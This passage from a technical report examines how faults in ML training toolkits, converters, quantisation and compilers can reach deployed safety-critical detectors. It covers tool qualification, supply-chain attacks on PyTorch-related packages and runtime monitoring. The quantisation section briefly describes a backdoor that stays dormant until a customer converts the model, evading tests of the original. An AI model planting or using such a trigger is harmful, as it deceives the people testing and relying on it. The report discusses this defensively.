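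4. It runs the distributed program with the same starting weights and data, reassembles the pieces from the different GPUs, and compares them with the reference. A difference well above the limit indicates a bug.
5. To find the source, it gives every layer fresh, matching inputs in both programs. An error in one layer then cannot spread to the next, so only the faulty layer differs.

Rounding errors accumulate from layer to layer, so one fixed limit for the whole network would not work. Jiang, Fu and colleagues prove that in a newly initialised transformer, the type of network behind most language models, the expected difference grows at most roughly in proportion to the number of layers. In their experiments, correct programs differed from the reference by about as much as a single rounding error, while the two bugs they plotted caused differences around 100 times as large.

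TTrace detected all 11 known silent bugs reproduced from Megatron-LM and its companion library TransformerEngine, and found three new ones in the latest versions. NVIDIA confirmed all three and had fixed two by the time of the paper. One of the known bugs made the program look up the wrong entries in its vocabulary table when several GPUs shared it. The loss curve took 4,000 steps, or 6 hours and 40 minutes, to differ from the correct one by 3 per cent, whereas TTrace found the bug in 54 seconds.

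The reference has to fit on one device, so engineers may have to test a smaller version of a large model. A clean result also applies only to the model and settings they tested. A bug that changes each step by less than the rounding limit would go undetected, even if its effect built up over thousands of steps.

### When the reference has the same fault

TTrace gives both programs the same data, so it cannot detect a data loader that repeats images or mixes up their labels. Both programs also use the same framework. If PyTorch calculates the gradient of hardswish wrongly, it will do so on one GPU and on eight, and TTrace will find no difference between the results.

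Engineers can check a gradient without a second program by changing the input slightly. Between −3 and 3, hardswish is f(x) = x(x + 3)/6, so its gradient at x = 1 should be 5/6, or 0.833. The numerical estimate agrees:

(f(1.01) − f(0.99)) / 0.02 = (0.67502 − 0.65835) / 0.02 ≈ 0.833

This check is unreliable at −3 and 3, where the function has corners. It also only shows that the gradient matches the function in the code, which may not be the function the engineers intended. The faulty average of 1.5 passes the check because the framework correctly calculates the gradient of the wrong loss.

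Comparing two frameworks can expose a bug only if they don't share it. Early versions of verl also had the averaging bug, which its developers fixed in November 2025. Before then, Limozin and colleagues could have compared verl with OpenRLHF and missed the bug, because both averaged the loss in the same wrong way. Unsloth's test did not need a second framework, because it changed only how the batch was divided, which should not affect the loss. Engineers can also calculate the correct loss by hand for a case as small as the 100-token example, provided they choose parts of unequal length.

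## Why can the deployed model behave differently from the one that was tested?

Suppose the toolkits trained the pedestrian detector exactly as specified, and it passed its tests on the training machine. The car still runs a different program, because the model goes through several more steps before it reaches the road:

1. **Export.** A tool saves the network's operations and weights in a file that other software can read, leaving out whatever only training needs.
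2. **Operator conversion.** A converter replaces each operation with its equivalent in the new format. In ONNX, a widely used exchange format, PyTorch's operation for finding the largest number in each row becomes two operations.
3. **Quantisation.** The engineers store the numbers less precisely, often as 8-bit integers instead of 32-bit decimals.
4. **Compilation.** A compiler merges and reorders operations so that they run quickly on the car's chip.
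5. **Runtime.** A program in the car prepares each camera image, runs the network and turns its output into boxes.

Even a correctly converted model can behave differently if the runtime changes how images are prepared. If the runtime swaps the red and blue channels or shrinks images by a different method, the network receives images unlike those in its tests. In *Moving Like a Human*, Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari (2026) trained a detector that lets a drone follow a person. They avoided this problem by passing every training clip through the same code that prepares images on the drone.

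### Converters and compilers

*Interoperability in Deep Learning* (Jajal, Kocinare and colleagues, 2023) examined 200 reported failures of the converters that turn PyTorch and TensorFlow models into ONNX. Of these, 56 per cent were crashes and 33 per cent produced a wrong model. Operator conversion accounted for 74 per cent of the failures.

They also converted published models and 3,544 randomly generated networks. Conversion changed the outputs of about 1 per cent of the published models and 9 per cent (320) of the generated networks. The 9 per cent understates the problem because most of the generated networks failed to convert or load. Among the 1,244 that ran, the figure was 26 per cent. Nearly all of the 320 contained a sequence of operations that appeared in none of the correctly converted networks, and the converters' own test suites covered few of these sequences. An unusual network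 design therefore needs more checking than a standard one.

Some of these differences may be harmless. Jajal and colleagues counted any difference of 10⁻⁷ or more. Single-precision numbers just above 1 are about 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ apart, so their rule requires outputs of 1 or more to match exactly. The tool that generated their random networks uses a limit of 10⁻³, which is 10,000 times looser.

Compilers have silent faults too. According to *Demystifying the Silence of Correctness Bugs in PyTorch Compiler*, wrong outputs from PyTorch's compiler accounted for 19.2 per cent of PyTorch's high-priority bug reports in the year to April 2025, almost as many as the compiler's crashes. In one of the 116 confirmed bugs of this kind that the study analysed, a program that should have returned 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 and 7 over six runs returned 2, 3, 4, 5, 5 and 5, because the compiler had reused an outdated version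 of the calculation. A test that ran the program once would have passed. Five existing testing tools together found only 33.8 per cent of the bugs in the study's benchmark.

### How rounding changes a decision

Even a correct conversion can change a decision. With 8 bits and a step of 0.01, a weight can take values from −1.27 to 1.27, and rounding moves it by up to 0.005. Suppose the detector's last layer combines two inputs, 0.9 and 0.5, and reports a pedestrian if the score is above 0.5:

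Original weights: 0.734 × 0.9 − 0.316 × 0.5 = 0.5026 (pedestrian)

Rounded weights: 0.73 × 0.9 − 0.32 × 0.5 = 0.4970 (no pedestrian)

Rounding the weights can change this score by at most 0.005 × (0.9 + 0.5) = 0.007, so the decision can flip only if the original score is within 0.007 of the threshold. A real network rounds in every layer, and the errors can add up to much more.

*CropCop* (2026) followed a plant-disease classifier through each stage of conversion. Between the quantised model and the final file, 6 of 16,363 decisions changed, all of them close calls. Two correct answers became wrong and three wrong answers became correct, so accuracy rose slightly. A pedestrian detector's close calls are likely to be people who are distant, badly lit or half hidden. A distant person's score may stay near the threshold for several frames, so rounding could cause several misses in a row.

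### Uneven losses from quantisation

Engineers usually choose the step size by running sample inputs through the network and recording the range of numbers in each layer, which they call calibration. A poor step size can make the model useless. *CucumberVision at the Edge* (2026) reports a detector that found nothing after quantisation because box coordinates and confidence scores shared one range. If coordinates run up to 640 and scores only up to 1, dividing the shared range into 255 equal steps makes each step about 2.5, so every score rounds to 0.

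Jafari and colleagues found a less obvious failure. Their detector had an average precision of 70.2 out of 100 before quantisation and 69.4 after careful calibration. With their library's default calibration, the same weights scored 36.1 and produced no error message. The default smooths the range of values over successive batches, so rare large values barely affect it. In this detector, those values represented the large boxes around people close to the camera, and the quantised model clipped them. In a car, these would be the people it had the least time to avoid. In a variant of the detector that retains information from earlier frames, using more calibration data lowered the score from 27.4 to 22.8.

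The best model before quantisation may be the worst one afterwards. Karjol and Hanna (2026), in *Edge AI for Automotive Vulnerable Road User Safety*, trained a large and a small detector on driving images, plus a second small one that learned partly from the large one's outputs. Precision here is the share of detections that are correct:

| Detector | Average precision, before → after | Precision, before → after | Recall, before → after |
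|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 59.5 → 45.6 | 71.8% → 54.6% | 55.4% → 41.6% |
| Small | 53.3 → 50.2 | 63.3% → 65.3% | 48.0% → 42.1% |
| Small, taught by the large one | 53.2 → 50.2 | 71.6% → 74.8% | 48.3% → 42.3% |

Karjol and Hanna emphasise that the third detector gives fewer false alarms. But all three detectors missed more objects after quantisation, which matters at least as much for pedestrian safety. The figures cover ten types of object, with no separate results for pedestrians after quantisation. They also come from a desktop graphics card instead of a car's computer.

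The loss is not always this large. Karimov, Imani and Kazakov (2025), in *Quantization Robustness to Input Degradations for Object Detection*, measured losses of about 3 to 7 per cent on clean images for detectors of the same family. They also tried calibrating with blurred and noisy images, but this did not consistently make the detectors more robust.

A small average drop in accuracy can hide a larger drop under particular conditions. In *Recti-Q* (2026), quantising weights to 4 bits reduced image classifiers' accuracy by less than 1 percentage point on the standard ImageNet test, but reduced one classifier's accuracy on sketches by more than 4 points. *CropCop* also found larger drops for rare plant classes, but its comparison included a switch to a smaller network. That switch probably caused most of the drop, because quantisation alone barely changed the class-balanced score.

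Compilation or quantisation can also activate behaviour that the tested model did not show. *Assessing the Potential for Catastrophic Failure in Dynamic Post-Training Quantization* (2025) produced two models with the same architecture and similar scores at full precision, but their scores differed by up to 25 per cent after quantisation. An attacker could exploit this by planting a backdoor that stays inactive until the customer converts the model, so tests of the original would not detect it.

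### A compiler bug at Anthropic

In August and September 2025, a compiler bug worsened some answers from Claude, Anthropic's language model. Claude is an online text service and was not controlling a vehicle or robot. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) explains how the bug arose and why tests missed it.

Claude writes text one token at a time. It gives every possible next token a probability, then picks one at random from the most likely tokens, enough of them that their probabilities add up to a threshold such as 0.99. To find these tokens, the software must sort probabilities that are spread over many chips. Anthropic used an approximate version of top-k, an operation that finds the k most probable tokens. The approximate version is faster because it may get some of the least probable of those k tokens wrong.

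The trouble began with an earlier fault:

1. In December 2024, engineers noticed that Claude occasionally lost its most probable token on Google's TPU chips when the settings told it always to choose that token. They added a workaround.
2. In August 2025, they traced this fault to a difference in precision. Claude calculated probabilities in a 16-bit format, but the compiler converted some operations to 32 bits for speed. Two operations could then disagree about which token was most probable, and the token could disappear.
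3. On 25 or 26 August (the postmortem gives both dates), they deployed new code that corrected the precision, and removed the workaround because they thought it was no longer needed.
4. The workaround had also been hiding a bug in the compiled top-k step. For certain batch sizes and model configurations, this step sometimes returned completely wrong results and could drop the most probable token.

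The bug appeared or disappeared depending on which operations ran before or after the top-k step, and even on whether debugging tools were switched on. The model's weights did not cause it, and the same code gave correct results on ordinary processors.

Anthropic confirmed that the bug affected Claude Haiku 3.5 and reversed the change for that model on 4 September, after nine or ten days. User reports about Opus 3 were also consistent with the bug, so Anthropic reversed the change there on 12 September. It could not reproduce the bug on Sonnet 4 but reversed the change as a precaution. Anthropic's earlier status notice, *Model output quality* (2025), had listed Sonnet 4 as affected from 26 August to 5 September.

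Two other faults in the same weeks confused the investigation. From 5 August to 4 September, a routing error sent some Sonnet 4 requests to servers set up for much longer texts. It affected 16 per cent of Sonnet 4 requests in the worst hour. A wrong server setting, deployed on 25 August, sometimes inserted Thai or Chinese characters into English answers until Anthropic reversed it on 2 September.

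Anthropic had run benchmarks, safety evaluations and spot checks, and tried changes on small groups first. The evaluations were noisy and missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from a single bad token. Privacy rules limited engineers' access to the conversations that had gone wrong, and the three faults produced different symptoms on different platforms. Engineers also had no clear way to link the growing number of complaints to particular changes.

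Anthropic replaced the approximate top-k step with an exact one, which by then was only slightly slower, and moved more operations to 32-bit precision. It also developed evaluations that better distinguish working from broken software, and said it would run quality checks continuously on the live service.

Much of this applies to an autonomous machine. Many object detectors also use a top-k step to keep their highest-scoring boxes, and a bug that dropped the best box could make a car miss a pedestrian. Software that tracks objects over several frames can recover from one missed detection, as Claude recovers from one bad token, so a test of the whole car might not reveal the fault. A car usually processes images in batches of a fixed size, so its engineers have fewer configurations to test than Anthropic did. But they can't rely on user complaints to reveal a fault, because the first sign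 may be a collision.

### Two engines with the same weights

Small numerical differences can have large effects in reinforcement learning for language models. Developers commonly use a fast inference engine to generate answers and a separate training engine to update the weights. *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that the engines use different kernels, precision and orders of addition, so they assign different probabilities to the same token even with identical weights.

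*Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) describes a case in which the inference engine continued "The problem states" with "that", while the most likely continuation in the training engine was a colon and a line break. The two engines assigned similar probabilities to most tokens, but in extreme cases one engine's probability for a token was about 2.7 times the other's.

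To measure the effect, the researchers built VeXact, an inference engine that matches the training engine bit for bit. They trained a 30-billion-parameter model once with VeXact and once with vLLM, a widely used engine. With vLLM, the average training reward reached 0.574, then fell to 0.255. With VeXact, it reached 0.753. Only the inference engine differed between the runs, so the mismatch between vLLM and the training engine caused the fall in reward. In a smaller experiment, 17.3 per cent of the changes in token probabilities went in the wrong direction with vLLM, and none did with VeXact.

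Developers can correct the training formula for the mismatch, but *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16* (2025) notes that a "deployment gap" remains. Training finds weights that work well in the training engine, but they may not be the best for the engine that will run them after deployment. The paper proposes using the same 16-bit format, FP16, in both engines.

A detector trained on labelled images wouldn't collapse in the same way, because its training does not switch between two engines, but it can still have a deployment gap. A robot's policy can have one too. A slightly different action changes what the robot's sensors measure next, so the difference can grow as the robot moves.

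### Comparing the deployed model with the tested one

Engineers can check a conversion by differential testing, with the tested model supplying the expected outputs:

1. They store raw camera images, along with the tested model's outputs and decisions.
2. They run the same images through the exported, quantised and compiled versions, and finally through the complete software on the car's computer. Starting from raw images means that the last run also checks the preprocessing.
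3. They compare the outputs after each stage, so that a large difference points to the stage that caused it.
4. They count changed decisions separately for groups such as cyclists, wheelchair users and people at night, and inspect each change.
5. They repeat the runs, since some compiler bugs appear only after several.

If the deployed and tested models make the same decision on each of 30,000 independent images, the engineers can be 95 per cent confident that the two would differ on fewer than 1 image in 10,000 under the same conditions. A deployed model that matches the tested one will also repeat its mistakes.

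Some numerical difference is normal, so engineers need to justify how much they allow. *MLPerf Automotive* (2025), a benchmark for comparing the speed of automotive systems, generally requires a converted model to keep 99 per cent of the original's accuracy, and 99.9 per cent for two of its vision models. A 99 per cent rule would be too weak for pedestrian safety. Suppose a detector finds 95 per cent of pedestrians in every group, and wheelchair users make up 2 per cent of the total. The rule allows its overall recall to fall to 94.05 per cent. If the whole loss fell on wheelchair users, the detector would find only 47.5 per cent of them. A better tolerance would be based on how far a score or box can move before the car brakes too late, and on how many stored images are that close to the limit.

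Engineers can avoid choosing a tolerance if they make two versions match bit for bit. VeXact does this by using the same kernels as the training engine and fixing the order of additions, even when the batch size changes. *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists such batch-invariant kernels among the remedies, along with higher precision. Fixing the order slows the computation somewhat. A quantised model cannot match its 32-bit original exactly, but engineers can simulate the quantised version on a workstation and require the car's chip to match the simulation. This is easier with whole numbers, because their sum does not depend on the order of addition. Both machines must still round the same way between layers.

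Under objective LM-06, EASA requires applicants to document any optimisation after training that may affect the model's behaviour, such as quantisation or pruning (removing parts of the network), and to assess its effect on behaviour or performance. They must do this as part of training and validation, so the optimised model goes through the later checks of the learning process. Conversions that should leave behaviour unchanged can wait until implementation, but applicants must state in advance how much the outputs may differ.

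EASA then wants applicants to rerun the test data on the implemented model before testing on the target hardware and with the sensors connected. They must also analyse how differences between the training and target platforms could affect the model, unless they verify all its properties on the target platform.

The draft aviation standard, ED-324/ARP6983, takes a similar approach, according to a preliminary account by Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*. Under the draft, engineers have to assess whether the implemented model is faithful to the trained one after integrating it into the wider system or software. They cannot verify this by checking individual pieces of software or hardware. The paper adds that under EASA's approach, any change to the platform that runs the model requires a new analysis of which objectives to reassess.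 Moving the same detector to a new chip would therefore require fresh evidence, even if its weights stayed the same.

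## How can anyone justify trust in the toolkits?

Engineers who build a pedestrian detector write only a small part of the software that trains and converts it. Safety engineers relied on other people's compilers and test programs long before machine learning. They justify that reliance through tool qualification, which means gathering evidence that a tool is reliable enough for people to use its output without checking it in full. The amount of evidence needed depends on how much harm the tool's errors could do and how likely later checks are to catch them.

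### How the standards grade a tool

In aviation, DO-178C grades airborne software from level A, where a failure could be catastrophic, to level D, where the effects would be minor. A companion document, DO-330, explains how to qualify tools. AdaCore's *DO-330/ED-215 tool qualification document* notes that other industries can use DO-330 too, provided their own standards define which tools need it. Under DO-178C, according to Rapita Systems, a company that sells verification tools, a tool needs qualification if it performs a required activity and nobody verifies its output. The strictest tool qualification level is TQL-1:

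| What the tool could do | Level A | Level B | Level C | Level D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insert an error into the airborne software | TQL-1 | TQL-2 | TQL-3 | TQL-4 |
| Miss an error, when engineers use its results to justify dropping other checks | TQL-4 | TQL-4 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |
| Miss an error, in other cases | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |

Analog Devices' *ISO 26262 essentials ensuring confidence in your software tools* sets out two judgements that engineers make about each tool when they apply ISO 26262 to road vehicles. The tool's impact is TI1 if a malfunction could not introduce a safety-related error or leave one undetected, and TI2 otherwise. Error detection is TD1 if the engineers are highly confident that they would prevent or catch the malfunction, TD2 if they are moderately confident, and TD3 otherwise. The two judgements determine the tool confidence level (TCL). A TI1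 tool is always TCL1, while a TI2 tool's level matches its detection class, so TD2 gives TCL2. Only TCL2 and TCL3 tools need qualification.

*Software Tool Qualification According to ISO 26262* explains that ISO 26262 adapts IEC 61508, the general standard for safety-related electronics. IEC 61508 classifies development tools by their role alone. A text editor is T1, a test tool that could miss a fault is T2, and a compiler, whose output ends up in the product, is T3.

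### Classifying a training framework and a compiler

Suppose the detector's engineers train it with PyTorch. A faulty gradient could give the detector worse weights, so PyTorch's impact is TI2. If the engineers watch only the loss curve, which usually falls even when the gradient is wrong, they must choose TD3. If they measure the finished detector on independent images, with separate results for night scenes, rain and wheelchair users, they should notice a fault that pushes performance on any of these groups below its limit. They could still miss a fault that affects a rarer combination, so TD2 is the best rating they could reasonably claim.

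The inference compiler is also TI2, because a bug in it could drop the box around a pedestrian. But engineers can find out what the compiled model should output for any image by running the tested model on it. If they require the car's chip to match a simulation of the quantised model bit for bit, over many images and long runs, they can argue for TD1. Comparing a few dozen images once could miss bugs that appear only after several runs.

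| Tool and later checks | ISO 26262 | DO-178C, for level C software | IEC 61508 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PyTorch, loss curve only | TCL3 | TQL-3 | T3 |
| PyTorch, independent tests for each kind of scene | TCL2 | TQL-3, unless the assessor accepts the tests as verification of the weights | T3 |
| Compiler, a few images compared once | TCL3 | TQL-3 | T3 |
| Compiler, extensive bit-for-bit comparison | TCL1 | None, if the assessor accepts the comparison as verification | T3 |

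These classifications are judgements, and another assessor might put PyTorch at TCL3 in both rows. A classification applies to one use of a tool in one project, as Semiconductor Engineering's *Demystifying EDA support for ISO 26262 tool qualification* points out, so a supplier cannot classify a tool for every customer.

### Why PyTorch is hard to qualify

ISO 26262 offers four ways to qualify a tool, but none suits PyTorch well. Engineers can cite past experience with the tool, evaluate its development process, validate it against its requirements, or use a tool that its makers developed to a safety standard.

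Past experience with a toolkit counts as evidence only if it comes from the same version and a similar use, and PyTorch's developers release a new version every few months. Long use is also weak evidence that a toolkit has no silent faults, because most of the ones Zhang and colleagues found in PyTorch had been there for years.

PyTorch's contributors do not follow a safety standard, and they have not written requirements that a tester could check in full. The documentation describes what each function calculates, but generally not how far the result may differ from the exact value. PyTorch also has more than 1,200 operations. On NVIDIA processors, it passes much of the arithmetic to NVIDIA libraries, such as cuDNN, whose source code customers cannot read.

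Engineers often run unproven software in a protected environment and monitor its inputs and outputs. SCSC considers this inappropriate for a machine-learning toolkit, because the toolkit is involved in too much of the process to isolate. SCSC suggests gathering evidence only for the parts a project uses, comparing independently written libraries, or experimenting with a library and then rewriting only the chosen algorithm from scratch.

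Gathering evidence for the parts in use is the most practical of these suggestions, since a detector may need only a few dozen of PyTorch's operations. Comparing libraries misses any bug they share, and a rewrite has new bugs and far fewer users to find them. ISO/PAS 8800 is newer guidance on AI in road vehicles. According to slides from exida, a safety certification company, it has a clause on confidence in AI development frameworks and tools.

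### Distrusting the training environment

Engineers can assume that PyTorch may be faulty and verify the model it produces instead of qualifying PyTorch itself. This approach is compatible with EASA's objective LM-03, under which EASA wants applicants to "document the credit sought from the training environment" and to qualify that environment accordingly. An applicant seeks credit by arguing, for example, that the weights are sound partly because the framework calculated the gradients correctly. An applicant who relies entirely on tests of the finished model seeks little or no credit and so has little to qualify.

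Bezzecchi and colleagues, who work for aircraft and avionics manufacturers, describe minimising reliance on the training environment as the preferred approach. LM-03 itself contains no such preference, and EASA suggests no means of complying with it, although it suggests means for most of the neighbouring objectives. A paper that EASA (2026) presented to aviation authorities in September applies similar reasoning to AI-based tools, which it says may not need qualification if someone fully and independently verifies their outputs. However, the paper covers tools that use AI, not the toolkits used to build AI.

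A strength of this approach is that tests of the finished detector put an upper bound on its likely failure rate, whatever software produced the weights. Similarly, aviation developers seldom qualify ordinary compilers, because they test the compiled program against detailed requirements and measure how much of the code the tests ran.

Neither of those checks works for a neural network. Suppose a training fault makes the detector miss a pedestrian in one image out of every 100,000. The chance that 30,000 random test images contain no such failure is

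(1 − 1/100,000)^30,000 ≈ 0.74

The detector would probably pass. In service, at ten images a second, the fault would appear about once every 2.8 hours on average.

How well this approach works therefore depends on the model. Engineers can verify much of what matters about the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks against the original advice table, without knowing which framework trained them. Nobody can write an equivalent table for street scenes, so the approach could still miss faults in rare scenes.

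The engineers also need to trust the test software, which should not share image-preparation code with the training software. They could write a separate test program that reads raw images, runs the model and counts the misses. It would be much smaller than PyTorch and have clear requirements. For level C software in aviation, the test program would probably need only TQL-5, compared with TQL-3 for the framework.

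*Formal Methods Tool Qualification* (Wagner, Cofer and colleagues, 2017) explores a similar idea for tools that prove properties of software. The proving tool produces a certificate, which a separate program checks, so engineers might need to qualify only the checker. This would help with the neural-network verifiers that sometimes return wrong results, but someone must still be able to write down the property to be proved.

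### Keeping the inference code small

Running a trained model takes much less code than training it. Each neuron in an ordinary layer, for instance, calculates

y_j = max(0, b_j + Σ w_ji x_i)

where the x_i are its inputs, the w_ji are its weights and b_j is a constant. This formula, together with the number format and the order of addition, is a complete requirement that a programmer can implement and a tester can check.

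Engineers can write the inference program themselves or use a restricted code generator. The generator supports only the operations the model needs and produces plain C code with loops of known length and a fixed amount of memory. ACETONE, a research tool from the French aerospace laboratory ONERA and partners, generates such code. Engineers can then compile the code with CompCert, a C compiler whose developers have mathematically proved that the compiled program behaves like the source code.

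EASA expects applicants to develop inference software under the usual rules for airborne software, with additions where needed, such as for memory management. Applicants must also list the tools and hardware that each conversion step uses.

Plain C code on an ordinary processor may be too slow to process ten images a second, which pushes engineers towards GPUs. EASA says GPUs will need their own guidance, because parts of the chip can interfere with each other in complex ways and the timing can vary. A small network with a few numerical inputs avoids this problem, but a large camera-based detector may not.

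Verifying an inference program also doesn't show that the weights it runs are good. For a pedestrian detector, it would be sensible to combine a small, well-tested inference program with extensive testing of the weights, although this would still not cover rare scenes.

### When someone attacks the toolkit

Toolkit faults can be deliberate as well as accidental. An attacker who gets code into a toolkit can choose a fault that the tests will miss. The Aerospace Industries Association's *Considering Security of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Essential in Aviation* (2024) identifies both the data and the environment in which engineers build a model as sources of risk. It warns that existing aviation standards, including DO-330, are not enough to protect against tampering. The draft aviation standard that SAE International and EUROCAE presented in August 2025 left information security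 out of its first issue.

Attackers have repeatedly got malicious code into machine-learning software. In December 2022, an attacker targeted torchtriton, a component that PyTorch's nightly (daily test) version needed and that PyTorch distributed from its own server. The attacker registered the same name on the Python Package Index (PyPI), the main public source of Python software, and Python's installer, pip, fetched the false package because it gave PyPI precedence. Infosecurity Magazine's *Malicious PyTorch Package Downloaded Thousands of Times* reports that Linux users who installed the nightly version through pip between 25 and 30 December were at risk. The false package uploaded sensitive data from their machines. More than 2,300 developers downloaded it in about a week, and PyTorch learned of it on 30 December.

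Ultralytics makes a popular family of object detectors, including the older one that SMIRK uses. In December 2024, attackers used a specially named proposal for a code change to get into the project's automated build system, which then published packages containing a cryptocurrency miner that was not in the public source code. The first malicious version was available for about half a day, until users noticed that the package did not match the source. A few days later, the attackers used a stolen upload token to publish two more versions.

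The 2026 case most relevant to training a detector involved PyTorch Lightning, a framework that simplifies training with PyTorch. On 30 April, attackers published versions 2.6.2 and 2.6.3 on PyPI with code that stole passwords and access keys. *Malicious PyTorch Lightning update hits AI supply chain security* (Paganini, 2026) reports that the code ran as soon as a program loaded the library. Three security companies confirmed the attack the same day, according to *PyTorch Lightning 2.6.2 / 2.6.3 Compromised on PyPI* (NewMaxx, 2026). Machine Herald (2026), an AI-written news site, cites a report that the packages were available for 42 minutes.

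Sonatype's *PyTorch Lightning Compromised With Two Malicious Package Versions Published* says that the attackers had taken over the publisher's account. But Lightning AI, the framework's developer, still described the cause as under investigation on 12 May, in an advisory that appears in OSV's *Compromise of PyTorch Lightning PyPi Package Versions* (2026).

Engineers can also pick up malicious code from a package unrelated to training. Attackers compromised LiteLLM, a library that connects programs to language models, in March 2026 and again in October. In March, a research scientist alerted others after the malware badly disrupted his computer, according to Help Net Security's *LiteLLM PyPI packages compromised in expanding TeamPCP supply chain attacks* (2026). The group behind the March attack had compromised Trivy, a security scanner, five days earlier.

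The October attack began with a leaked master key that nobody had revoked. The Hacker News reports in *Leaked LiteLLM Master Key Let Attackers Steal GitHub Tokens* (2026) that the attackers used the key to take over LiteLLM's release process. Arghire adds in *LiteLLM Compromised in Fresh Supply Chain Attack* (2026) that they both submitted and approved the malicious packages. Mandava, Govindarajan and colleagues explain in *Inside the LiteLLM 1.107.0 supply chain compromise* (2026) that the malware used Python's startup hooks. Code in these hooks runs whenever Python starts, so a training program in the same Python installation could trigger it without using LiteLLM. In November, attackers published two malicious versions of Microsoft's Agent Framework in about half an hour, according to Fadilpašić's *Microsoft's official Agent Framework Python package on PyPI hijacked* (2026).

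The malware in these reports targeted credentials or computing power, not trained models. But code running inside a training program can change the gradients, or replace the weights as the program saves them. People noticed some of these attacks because a computer misbehaved or a package looked wrong, but a small change to a detector's weights would cause neither symptom.

### Which precautions would have worked?

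Engineers can pin their software by fixing the exact version of every package and storing a checksum of each file. The installer then rejects a different file with the same name, such as the false torchtriton, and does not fetch new releases automatically. Pinning fails if the team updates while a malicious version is available. Waiting two weeks before adopting a release would have outlasted all three attacks on training software, but it also delays fixes for accidental bugs.

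Checking digital signatures can expose an impostor's package, but it doesn't protect against attackers who control the publisher's account or build system, because their packages can carry a valid signature.

With a reproducible build, anyone can build the package from its public source code and get an identical file. A mismatch can reveal code added after the source was published. Engineers could apply the same check to training by repeating the training run on a second, clean machine with the same data, random seed and order of arithmetic, then comparing the weights bit for bit. This would double the computation needed for training. EASA asks for evidence that training is reproducible, but its suggested methods measure how much the results vary and do not require identical weights.

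A software bill of materials lists every component in a product and its version, including the components that other components depend on. An AI bill of materials adds the datasets, pretrained models and training settings. Engineers can use both to find affected models once someone discovers a fault, though neither stops an attack. To trace faults in the training software, they need a list that includes it. A list of the software in the car would leave out PyTorch Lightning, which is used to train the model before it is installed there.

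The table compares these precautions against the three attacks and the accidental loss-averaging bug that several training libraries shared:

| Precaution | False torchtriton, 2022 | Ultralytics, 2024 | PyTorch Lightning, 2026 | Loss-averaging bug |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pinned versions with checksums | Blocked | Blocked, unless the team updated during the attack | Blocked, unless the team updated during the attack | Not caught |
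| Signature from the publisher | Blocked | Not caught in versions from the project's own build system | Probably not caught, if the attackers controlled the account | Not caught |
| Independent rebuild from source | Caught | Caught | Caught, if the public source was clean | Not caught |
| Bill of materials covering training | Finds affected models later | Finds affected models later | Finds affected models later | Finds affected models later |

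Lightning AI told affected users to replace their credentials, rebuild their systems from a clean state and return to version 2.6.1. The advisory did not say what to do with models trained on those systems. For a pedestrian detector, the safest course would be to discard the weights and retrain on a clean machine, because no test could show that the malicious code had not altered them.

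## Can the faults that remain be found after deployment?

A pedestrian detector can pass every test and still enter service with faults, such as a high miss rate in a kind of fog that no tester tried. Engineers can look for these faults by monitoring the detector while it works. They can check its inputs for blurred, frozen or unusually dark pictures, and track the numbers inside the network (its activations), its confidence scores, and whether it agrees with the radar or a second network. Changes over time can also be a warning, as when the Uber car in Tempe switched its label for the same woman several times in under six seconds.

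Engineers can also count outcomes such as hard braking, near misses, complaints and police citations. These come too late to prevent the first incident, but they are the most direct evidence that something is wrong.

An alarm only helps if the car can respond safely. One of SCSC's objectives for the architecture around a model is that "operational inputs inconsistent with training inputs are tolerated". When SMIRK flags an image as unfamiliar, it does not brake for the pedestrian detected in it, so a false alarm could lead to a pedestrian's death. A self-driving car might instead slow down or ask a person at a remote centre for help.

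### Recognising an unfamiliar image

An out-of-distribution detector looks for inputs unlike the training data. One common type measures how far a new image is from its nearest neighbours in the training set:

1. Engineers run the training images through the network and save the activations of one of its last layers, perhaps 512 numbers per image. They scale each list of numbers to the same length.
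2. They do the same for validation images, which the network did not train on, and measure the distance from each one to its 50th-nearest training image. Using the 50th means that a few odd training images can't make an odd input look familiar.
3. They set a limit that 99 per cent of the validation images fall below.
4. In service, the monitor measures the same distance for each camera image and raises an alarm if it is above the limit.

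The distance measures how unfamiliar an image is, but a detector can also get familiar images wrong. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024) notes that even the training data often contain images that the model misclassifies. Suppose a detector misses 100 people in a test, 10 of them in unfamiliar images and 90 in familiar ones. A monitor that flags every unfamiliar image and nothing else would score perfectly as an out-of-distribution detector but catch only 10 of the 100 misses.

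Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, argue that engineers should judge monitors by how many wrong predictions they catch. In their experiments, very good out-of-distribution detection results could give a false impression of safety, and did not show which monitor caught errors best. The monitors also improved when the researchers removed training examples that the model got wrong. Judging a monitor this way requires labelled images, so engineers have to do most of it before deployment.

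A newer idea is to check whether the network has a sound basis for its answer. EASA's guidance distinguishes between monitoring the input, the output and the model's internal representation of the situation. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) proposes a monitor for the internal representation, which would discard a prediction if the activations lacked the features that the network's final stage has been shown to rely on. This check could reject a prediction even if the image looked normal and the network was confident in its answer.

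### Six false alarms a minute

Suppose a monitor checks ten images a second and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the familiar ones. It checks 600 images a minute, so it raises about six false alarms a minute. Suppose also that 1 image in 100,000 is truly unfamiliar and that the monitor catches 95 per cent of those. In 100,000 images, or just under three hours of driving, we should expect:

Real alarms: 1 × 0.95 = 0.95

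False alarms: 99,999 × 0.01 ≈ 1,000

Share of alarms that are real: 0.95 / (0.95 + 1,000) ≈ 0.00095

Only about 1 alarm in 1,000 is real. A car that braked at every alarm would be unusable, and a remote operator would soon learn to dismiss them. Catching all the unfamiliar images instead of 95 per cent would hardly raise the share of alarms that are real, because familiar images cause nearly all the alarms. For half the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 100,000.

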